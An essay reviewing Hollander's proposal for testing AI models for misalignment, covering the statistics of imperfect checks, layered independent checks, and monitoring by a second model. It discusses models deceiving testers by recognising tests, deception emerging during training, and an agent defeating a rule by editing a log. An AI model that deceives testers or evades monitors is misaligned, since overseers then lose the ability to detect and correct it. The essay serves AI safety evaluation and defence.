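If a check misses 2% of misaligned models and half of all attempts produce an aligned model, the chance that a model that passes is misaligned is about 2%. If only one attempt in 100 produces an aligned model, the chance is 66%. The developers would need about two attempts on average to get a pass in the first case and about 34 in the second, so a long series of failures is a reason to distrust the eventual pass. The formula assumes that the miss rate, *m*, stays the same, but it will rise if retraining teaches the model to evade the check.

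The essay proposes using many different checks. Six independent checks that each miss 20% of misaligned models would together miss 0.2⁶, or about one in 16,000, which reduces the 66% to 0.6%. But independence is a strong assumption, as the 27 separately written versions of one program showed. Anthropic expects about half a dozen good checks to be enough for systems roughly as capable as human experts, but expects the approach to start failing for systems that reason much better than people.

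Some readers of Hollander's proposal doubt that coverage helps against a model that is trying to deceive its testers. One argued that beyond a certain level of ability, the only difference between situations that matters is whether the model thinks it is being tested, and testers can hardly vary that inside a test. Hollander concedes that coverage isn't enough against such a model, but replies that the model's belief about being tested depends on many separate cues. Testers can measure how easily a model tells tests from real use, and make the two more alike. They can also test the monitors and barriers around a model without having to fool it.

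Hollander also suspects that deception develops gradually during training. If so, testers could give each saved version of the model pairs of scenarios that differ only in whether anyone seems to be watching. A difference in behaviour within the pairs that appears and then grows from version to version would be a warning. Hollander acknowledges that this fails if deception develops suddenly or if the early versions can already recognise the test.

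Another reader questioned whether the method would help developers who try to give a model good character instead of detailed rules, since experience doesn't make a chief executive more ethical. Hollander answered that the tests show where the training worked and where it didn't, and aren't meant to improve the model's character. Hollander added that a developer who has written few rules has more unexplored situations to worry about. This reply is convincing for a model that behaves the same whether or not it is being tested.

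### Accidents and adversaries

A failure rate measures how often a system fails by accident, which is what engineers want to know when they test for safety. It is much less useful for security, where an adversary looks for the case that fails. Suppose a barrier has a weakness in one situation out of 10,000. An agent that meets situations at random will rarely find it. If 1,200 agents each try 100 different situations and share what they learn, they will almost certainly find it.

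Hollander classes most of the proposed testing as safety work, which aims to keep a mostly aligned model from going wrong in unusual situations. Containing a model that is already working against its developers is a security problem, which Hollander considers extremely hard.

Simple rules are useful for both purposes, but they need a different kind of protection against an adversary. Knowing the payment rule doesn't help an agent if the bank enforces the rule and the agent can't forge a confirmation. If the rule only triggers an entry in a log that the agent can edit, knowing the rule may be enough to defeat it. OpenAI now recommends using several independent controls for each security goal and having its own AI systems constantly try to break the conditions those controls are supposed to guarantee.

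If a second AI model monitors the first, the two may overlook the same things if their training was similar, even if they never communicate. Hollander recommends choosing the monitor from a different family of models. He would test the agent alone in a sandbox, then the monitor alone on recorded violations, before testing them together, because a good monitor can hide the fact that the agent is getting worse.
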